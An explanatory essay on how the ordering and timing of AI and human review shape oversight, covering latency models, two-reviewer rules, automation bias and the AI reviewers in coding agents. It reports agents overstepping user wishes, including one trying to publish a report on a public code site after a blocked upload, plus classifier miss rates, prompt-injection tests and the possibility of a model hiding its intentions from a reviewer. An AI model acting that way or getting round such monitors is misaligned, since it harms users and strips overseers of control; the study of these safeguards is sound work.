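# How the ordering and timing of AI and human review shapes oversight

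## Where a human check can sit, and what delay costs

Human oversight of AI typically means that at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. This definition comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. The practice is older than current AI, since pilots and radiologists have worked alongside automated aids for decades. It has become more pressing as AI models have turned into agents that run code, send messages and change records instead of only giving advice.

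The EU's AI Act legally requires oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, but the requirement does not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

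An AI system and a person often check the same thing, such as a mammogram, a tax return or a command that an agent is about to run. The designer of such a check has to decide who judges first and whether the check comes before or after the action takes effect. Deciding one does not settle the other, though people often conflate them.

### Who judges first, and when

In Major League Baseball, a human umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike, and a player who disagrees can have an automated system judge it again. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) lists 4,452 challenges, of which 53.3% overturned the umpire. Players challenge the calls they think are wrong, so this figure is a poor guide to umpires' overall accuracy. With email, the machine goes first. A spam filter judges every message, and the person mostly sees what it lets through. Person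 and machine can also judge separately. ETS (2014), the organisation behind the GRE admissions test, described a design in which one human rater and a scoring program both mark an essay. The human mark stands if the two marks agree; otherwise, a second person marks the essay and ETS averages the two human marks.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the clearest account of timing, distinguishing a gate from a switch. At a gate, nothing happens until the person acts. With a switch, the system proceeds by default and the person can stop or change what it does. The two correspond to adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. If the reviewer falls asleep, every action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

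For Baum and Laux, a check counts as "before" if the person can intervene before that particular output takes effect, however much time has passed. A committee that reads a week's decisions on Friday and releases them on Monday is slow, but it is still checking beforehand.

Whether a review comes before or after the action also depends on which action is meant. Under WISeR, a pilot that the US Medicare programme began in six states in January 2026, technology companies review requests for certain procedures. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a doctor can seek approval before treating the patient or skip that step and face a review before payment. Both reviews happen before Medicare pays, but the second happens after the patient has been treated.

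Five arrangements recur in the cases that follow.

Under *prior approval*, a person or an AI reviewer must allow an action before it happens. A shop assistant who needs a manager's key to issue a refund works under prior approval, and so does a coding agent that must ask before it runs a command.

*Pre-screening* is an automated check that sorts cases before a person sees them. The sorting determines which cases the person reviews, or how closely. A spam filter is an everyday example.

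An *after-the-fact audit* reviews actions that have already taken effect, usually from records, as when someone reads a card statement at the end of the month. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied such an audit in education, where tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers.

*Sampled review* covers only some cases, chosen at random or by a rule. Ticket inspectors do this when they board only some trains, and tax authorities do it on a large scale.

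With *asynchronous escalation*, the system sends a suspicious case to a person and carries on without waiting for the answer. For example, a bank might let a card payment through and then text the customer to ask whether it was genuine. This only works if the system can detect that something is wrong and has a way to alert a person. EDPS warns that a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on, because nobody built a way for it to hand the case over.

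Designers can combine these arrangements, as WISeR does with pre-screening and prior approval. CMS wants the companies' technology to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a clinician must review every refusal.

### The cost of a late answer

A simple model shows what lateness does to a check. Let *d* be the share of harmful cases that a reviewer catches. The rest are *misses*, harmful cases that the reviewer passes as harmless (statisticians say "false negatives"). Let *L* be the *review latency*, the time between an action and the moment the reviewer's decision about it takes effect, which includes any time the case spends in a queue. And let *F(L)* be the share of the harm that has happened by then. If nobody can undo harm once it has happened, the review prevents at most

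d × (1 − F(L))

of the total.

Suppose the harm from a bad action builds up evenly over ten days. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful cases and acts after one day prevents 0.90 × 0.90, or 81% of the harm. A more careful reviewer who catches 99% but acts after five days prevents 0.99 × 0.50, or 49.5%. To match the quick reviewer, the careful one would have to act within about 1.8 days, so a catch rate nine percentage points higher makes up for only about twenty hours of extra delay.

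The result is an upper limit because a reviewer who spots a problem may be unable to stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for assessing oversight, distinguishes whether the overseer has the authority and skill to act from whether any useful intervention is available, given the time pressure and the consequences of delay. The model also treats all harmful cases as equally bad. Even with no delay, a reviewer who catches nine cases in ten but misses the worst one prevents much less than 90% of the harm.

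Harm seldom builds up evenly. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* that, on Facebook around the time of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, 90% of engagement with a post came within 30 hours. If harm tracks engagement, a flawless reviewer who acts at hour 30 can prevent only a tenth of it.

A faster check can lower *d*, which usually depends on *L*. Some harms become visible only as a pattern across many actions, each of which looks innocent alone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for AI agents, where people who intervene on every action lose the autonomy that made the agent worth using, but people who wait for patterns may see them only after the harm is done. In the model, the best latency is the one that maximizes d × (1 − F(L)), which need not be the shortest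 available.

When harm is complete at once, F(L) equals 1 from the start, and a later review prevents none of that harm but can prevent repeats. If a faulty agent would send one damaging email a day for thirty days, an audit that finds the fault after the fifth email cannot recall those five, but it can stop the other twenty-five. When even one instance is unacceptable and events move too fast for approval, people can set limits in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking. A driver cannot correct it in the moment but may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

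### Reversibility and the cost of waiting

In the model, past harm was permanent. *Reversibility* is the extent to which someone can undo an action and its effects. If the reviewer can repair a share *r* of the harm already done, the ceiling rises to d × (1 − (1 − r) × F(L)). In the ten-day example, the quick reviewer stays ahead until r reaches about 78%. Above that, the slower, more accurate reviewer does better, and if harm is fully reversible, only accuracy matters. The AI Act provides for both reversible and irreversible harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, overseers must be able to override or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state.

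Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) by agents built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. A rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would therefore stop an agent about once every 125 actions. These figures have limits, because an AI model classified the calls, the data date from late 2025 and early 2026, and the analysis took each call in isolation. It would miss a series of reversible steps that together did lasting damage. Being able to reverse an action also helps little if nobody notices it in time.

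Under prior approval, F(L) is zero because nothing has happened yet, so the check prevents the full share *d*. The drawback of delay is then that harmless cases wait too. Their number depends on *prevalence*, the share of cases under review that are harmful. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful and each request waits three days, harmless requests account for 2,970 of the 3,000 days of waiting.

Whether a delay is tolerable depends on what is waiting. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* (2026) estimates that a baseball challenge takes 15 to 20 seconds. In the Medicare pilot, CMS allows about three days for an ordinary request and two for an urgent one, and it excludes emergency care. Even so, within three months of launch CMS had written to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork or denial patterns it questioned, according to Hanson's *AI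 Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (2026).

As a partial remedy for agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the software trace which planned steps depend on the held action, suspend only those, and let the rest continue. Once the person answers, the software checks the suspended steps against current conditions before running them. This keeps the human check where it matters and reduces the temptation to remove it.

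### Two reviewers

How much a second reviewer helps depends on the rule for combining the two reviewers' answers. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the two basic rules that medicine uses: call a case positive only if both tests are positive, or call it positive if either one is. In oversight, the equivalent rules are to stop an action only if both reviewers object, or to stop it if either one does.

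Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of harmful cases, another catches 80%, and their errors are independent. If both must object to stop a case, they stop 72% of harmful cases (0.90 × 0.80), fewer than either would stop alone. If either can stop a case, they stop 98%, because both miss only 2% (0.10 × 0.20). Requiring both to object also reduces *false alarms*, harmless cases that a reviewer flags, while letting either object increases them. With false-alarm rates of 10% and 5%, the combined rate is 0.5% if both must object and 14.5% if either can.

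| Arrangement | Harmful cases stopped | Harmless cases stopped | Share of stopped cases that are harmful, at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer alone | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Second reviewer alone | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Both must object | 72% | 0.5% | 59% |
| Either can object | 98% | 14.5% | 6% |

The last column shows how much prevalence matters. Among 10,000 cases with 100 harmful ones, the "either" rule stops 98 harmful cases and about 1,436 harmless ones. If only one case in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 1% of the "either" rule's stops are justified, and even under the "both" rule the share drops to about 13%. People who handle this many false alarms may well stop taking them seriously.

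The "both must object" arithmetic also applies when a machine pre-screens cases for human review. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, which discusses tests for tropical diseases, gives the same product formula for tests in series, where only people who test positive on the first take the second. If the 90% reviewer in the table is a machine that screens cases for the other reviewer, a person, then that person sees 1,080 cases instead of 10,000, but ten harmful cases never reach a person.

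The AI Act applies the "either" rule to systems that identify people from biometric data, such as a face. It generally bars any action on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so one refusal is enough to block action.

### Shared blind spots

All of these figures depend on the assumption that errors are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that analysts commonly make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics, and that real test results may well be correlated. Two reviewers who work from the same incomplete record will tend to miss the same things. Two copies of one AI model are an even clearer example of correlated errors, and an attacker who learns to fool one copy has probably learned to fool both.

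*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, corrects for this by adding a covariance term, *c*, which measures how much more often the two tests catch the same case than they would by chance. The "both" rule then stops 72% + *c* of harmful cases, and the "either" rule stops 98% − *c*. At worst, the second reviewer misses everything the first one misses, so *c* is 8 percentage points and the "either" rule stops 90%, the same as the first reviewer alone. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests depend positively on each other, the second catches a smaller share of what the first one missed.

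Overlap between reviewers can raise the "both" rule's catch rate from 72% to as much as 80%. But if the reviewers also share false alarms, the combined false alarm rate can rise tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, and people adopt this rule mainly to avoid false alarms. If the overlap is complete, using two reviewers gives the same result as using one.

Procedure can create such overlap even between able reviewers. A reviewer makes an *independent judgment* before seeing what the other decided. Hospitals often ask two nurses to check a drug dose. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required second checks, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second nurse, and those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

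### Automation bias

When the first opinion comes from a machine, this problem is called *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers documented it in aviation long before current AI, and that it is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, which is a modest requirement because awareness of a bias does not remove it.

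*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that indicates the size of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The drop among experts is hard to dismiss, but the percentages do not carry over to a working clinic because the experimenters simulated the AI and chose its error rate.

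Automation bias can also occur when a system gives no alert. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes a related habit of treating the absence of an alert as active reassurance. Pre-screening invites errors of omission. If a person gives a case only a quick look because the software marked it as low-risk, the human check is weakest on the cases the software has missed.

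## Coding agents that ask before acting

A coding agent is an AI model that does programming work by reading and editing files and running commands. Coding agents ask for approval so often that prior approval is unusually hard to sustain. Two of the best known, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, originally relied on the user to approve risky actions. In 2026, both companies added an AI reviewer that can do most of the approving instead.

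### How a permission prompt works

The model inside a coding agent cannot run anything by itself. It writes out an action, such as a command to delete a folder, and the program around it decides whether to run it. The program first checks the action against a list of rules. Some actions, such as reading a file, run at once. If the rules neither allow nor block the action, the program pauses the agent and shows the user the proposed command. The user can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind. If the user approves, the program runs the command and passes the output back to the model, which then proposes its next action.

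Codex's *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, limits what it can do without asking. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Codex can by default read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands. Anything else needs the user's approval, even though it is often a routine network request.

A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions in a day. As a result, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is usually called *approval fatigue*. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and 97% by August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

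Many users also weaken or turn off the check themselves. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A common rule allows any command that starts with "python", and a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Trębacz and colleagues found the same rule among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. The alternative to an AI reviewer is therefore a human check that is often hurried and sometimes absent.

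### An AI reviewer in the user's place

Claude Code's *auto mode* sends only some actions to the AI reviewer. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching text, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code. Auto mode applies the user's permission rules only if they are narrow. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a *classifier*, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action before it runs.

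The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

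This is another "both must object" rule, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would block about 849 harmless ones and catch nine of the ten dangerous ones. The two stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and catch eight dangerous ones. Few developers would tolerate the first stage alone. The 17% miss rate is a rough figure because a sample of 52 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

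In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no rewording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic deliberately gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, withholding the agent's explanations and the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier's decision, and an attacker cannot reach the classifier directly with a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads. (A separate scanner checks that material and warns the agent if something looks suspicious.) This protects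 the classifier's independent judgment but limits its context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, keeps the sandbox, but when Codex asks to do something outside it, a separate agent reviews the request instead of the user. That agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. One reason for separating the two roles, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that training pushes the main agent to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle.

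Users may not know which kind of reviewer they have. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Even with "Needs approval" selected in Claude, an AI reviewer sometimes approved actions without notifying the user. In one case, it approved the creation of an email draft. Codex let users turn Auto-review on or off, but only for every tool in the session at once.

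### After a refusal

When the AI reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually keeps working. The program sends the agent the refusal and the reason for it, with instructions to look for a safer route rather than a way around the block. A false alarm then leads to one retry instead of a halted session. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals.

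An agent's fallback is sometimes worse than its original plan. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Anthropic has since put sending code or secrets to outside parties in a category that the classifier is meant never to approve. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

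In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session. The agent then waits for a person's answer, so this is prior approval rather than asynchronous escalation. If the agent is running unattended, the program shuts it down instead. Codex also stops automatically after repeated refusals.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer path after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people answered 3 requests instead of 720. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox's setup.

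The snapshot shows how many actions Auto-review refused, but not whether the 713 approvals were right. In separate tests on artificial cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's wishes. OpenAI says it is no guarantee, since testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not review actions. Catching this requires other checks, such as monitoring the model's reasoning or reviewing past transcripts.

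### A planted command in 1,053 sessions

Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, more than the 97% that Claude Code users approve. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer will approve nearly all requests if nearly all are harmless. To measure attention, researchers need requests they know are dangerous. Anthropic planted some in a controlled trial that it published in August 2026.

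Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage. The classifier also judged the same commands.

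The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Both blocked 137 commands, and both allowed the remaining 110.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
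| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is just over half a percentage point more than the classifier alone, and it required a person to answer prompts throughout every session.

Some of this shortfall comes from shared blind spots. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they stopped only 6. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so some commands were probably hard for both to catch. The larger cause is that testers caught few commands of either kind. A reviewer who caught half of the commands that the classifier missed would have added 5.5 percentage points.

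Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change that also makes the product more convenient. The testers weren't protecting their own projects and knew less than a project's usual developer about which commands were normal there, both of which probably lowered their catch rate. Knowing they were being evaluated may have raised it. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the trial, so the closest available figure for the classifier is the 0.4% from its earlier test.

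These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own work. They are less likely to reverse the ranking, since a developer would have to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did to match the classifier. But the comparison is with people who click through prompts, so it is weak evidence about people who check carefully. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action with care. When the company made auto mode the default in August, it still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

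### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic reports a gap at every severity level it tested.

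The comparison is weaker evidence than the trial. Its percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. For instance, if an attempted action that auto mode blocked is enough to get a session flagged, the auto mode group will contain more sessions in which nothing bad happened. The grader was also a model, and its error rate may differ between the two groups.

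Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a marketing article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and then verifies each action by hand. It also describes an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, who uses auto mode for all coding but personally checks comments on colleagues' code before they go out. If many users behave this way, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause severe harm, and the manual figure will be higher even if both reviewers are equally good. The trial avoids this problem because the tester and the classifier judged the same commands.

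Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier against deliberate attacks by inserting artificial ones into records of real coding work. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

A second firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence that auto mode works, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. The Codex results are better evidence of what an AI reviewer adds. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two-thirds. Anthropic commissioned this comparison with its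 competitor, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review before the results came out.

### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have long studied a similar failure in visual search, the task of finding a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people who searched cluttered images missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did, even though the targets were no harder to see. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

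Later experiments suggest that people adjust in two ways when targets are rare. They give up sooner on each image, because nearly every search finds nothing, and they require stronger evidence before reporting a target. Both habits are sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible. Someone who approves all of 1,000 requests, one of which is dangerous, is right 99.9% of the time but lets the dangerous request through.

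Some of the misses are errors in responding rather than in perception. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that they had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. Wolfe's group later found that being able to correct answers helped much less in harder searches. A permission prompt doesn't allow such corrections, because the command runs as soon as the user clicks.

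Low prevalence alone cannot explain the result of the Claude Code trial. Participants in the visual-search experiments found about 70% of the rare targets, while the testers in the trial found 13.6% of theirs. The search participants knew what they were looking for and had no other job. The testers were busy with a coding task, had no instruction to look for danger, and had to understand a command instead of recognising a shape. Trębacz and colleagues mention both fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons users approve commands whose consequences they do not understand, and more attention alone would not fix the lack of expertise.

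The same users object much more often when Claude Code presents a plan before it starts work. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this as a move from overseeing single steps to overseeing the overall strategy, where users most want to exercise judgment. The prevalence of problems probably contributes too. A plan can be wrong in many ordinary ways, such as misreading the request or choosing an approach the user dislikes, so reviewers find problems often enough to keep looking.

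A 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one, since most rejections may concern taste or efficiency. The agent may also depart from the plan after the user approves it. Even engaged experts can defer to an agent without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 analysts worked with an AI agent that leaned towards one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. They followed its lean on 86% of analytical decisions, yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

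### From approving to interrupting

People approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience with Claude Code. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, The Decoder reports. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

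One reading is that experienced users have replaced one kind of oversight with another. Instead of approving each step, they watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have exchanged a gate for a switch, which means that the agent carries on if they look away. The figures do not show how closely they watch, or whether the interruptions prevent harm or merely redirect the work. Anthropic adds that Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so part of the trend may reflect people adjusting the settings to their taste as they get to know the product. (The study predates the change of default in August.)

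The agent can also pause and consult the user. Anthropic reports that Claude stops to ask roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. These questions direct human attention to the points where the agent is unsure, but they don't help with actions the agent is confidently wrong about, including most of the overreach that auto mode's classifier is meant to catch.

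Interviews with developers suggest that the permission prompt is a small part of how they keep control. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers set limits before starting the agent, planned jointly with it, monitored it as it ran and reviewed its code afterwards. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it had passed its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That is reasonable for everyday bugs, but tests only cover the failures their author thought of, which are unlikely to include an agent deleting a database unasked.

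### Whether agents wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that approval fatigue does more harm than a night's sleep can repair, and that the design of current agents causes that harm.

They argue that reviewing an agent's final output is not enough, because some errors leave no trace there and some actions are irreversible, so someone has to assess the agent while it works. That person is usually also the user, who must follow a fast stream of plans, commands and results while trying to get a job done. People in this position fall back on quick judgments. Over months, they also lose practice at the work, and with it the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as it handles more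 by itself.

Mitchell and colleagues add a mechanism that is specific to AI. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour agents that write confident, oversimplified summaries, which make careless approval even more likely. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training rewards approval when the real goal is well-checked work.

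Some steps of this argument have better evidence than others. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial fits the claim about fatigue within a session, but a few hours of prompts cannot show that skills decay over months. The paper's evidence for that decay comes mainly from studies of other kinds of automation and AI use, along with developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. The paper presents the training loop as a possibility and documents no case of it.

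Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because people seldom read explanations closely and may trust an agent more merely because it offers one. They acknowledge that users may dislike the designs they propose, because these make users think harder.

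Those proposals include having users write down their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into a single review, enforcing breaks, and planting known errors to test whether the overseer is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting software handle checks that need no judgment and reserving human approval for decisions that do. The two companies agree with them on this more than the paper's title suggests. Auto mode and Auto-review both remove hundreds of routine prompts and leave the person with a handful of requests, a far larger share of which should be dangerous. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people should judge those requests better.

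But fewer interruptions may also make each one harder to handle, an example of the irony of automation. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, and one engineer in the article describes an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A person who returns after three refusals in a row may have to make sense of hours of work that nobody followed, just when the agent has run into trouble. Anthropic's trial tested people on one dangerous request among many routine ones, so it did not measure how well they handle this situation.

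## Experiments on whether the person or the AI judges first

Mitchell and colleagues advise users to write down their own view before they see the agent's. This assumes that people who have already reached a conclusion are harder to mislead. Several research teams have tested this by giving people the same kind of case and the same AI advice, but varying whether they made their own judgment before or after seeing it. In some experiments, people who judged first resisted wrong advice slightly better. But they also resisted correct advice, and in two medical studies they were less accurate overall than people who saw the AI's answer at the start.

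Psychologists call the tendency behind these results *anchoring*. People start from the first answer they consider and adjust it too little when they learn more. That first answer can be the AI's or the person's own.

### X-rays of dogs

For *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded a diagnosis first, then revealed the AI's assessment and could revise their own. The AI gave a probability for every finding and put a red flag next to any that reached 60%.

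Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The flag's effect is easiest to see around the 60% threshold, because the AI's estimates just above and just below it are almost the same. Crossing the threshold raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and by 11 points in the judge-first group.

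The judge-first group anchored on their own diagnoses instead. They changed only 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those that had conflicted with the AI's. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the AI-first group. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. Judging first added no measurable time, since both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image.

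Accuracy was 91% for the AI-first group, 90% for the judge-first group and 94% for the AI alone. These percentages overstate how well all three performed, because only 7% of the possible findings were present, and a radiologist who reported nothing on any image would have scored 93%.

Separating the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones is more useful, and Fogliato and colleagues did this for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. When the AI was right, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time and the judge-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If these differences are real, seeing the AI's answer first raises accuracy by two points when the AI is right and lowers it by four when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. But with 19 participants, gaps this small could easily be due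 to chance.

### Simulated criminal cases

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at wrong advice in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain, almost none with a background in justice, to read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also rated each case. Its rating matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third.

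One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first, then confirmed or changed the AI's rating.

In the third case, 66.2% of the judge-first group gave an accurate judgment, compared with 36.8% of the AI-first group. This gap is weaker support for judging first than it looks, because the judge-first group had not yet seen the wrong advice. Once they had seen it, 43.2% gave an accurate answer, compared with 34.2% of the AI-first group at the equivalent step, and the difference was not statistically significant.

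A second experiment with 260 Spanish speakers used nine cases, three of them with wrong advice, and left out the more ambiguous testimony. The judge-first group again gave more accurate opinions before the advice appeared. After seeing the advice, 31.3% of that group and 29.5% of the AI-first group answered all three misleading cases accurately, so judging first no longer protected people from wrong advice.

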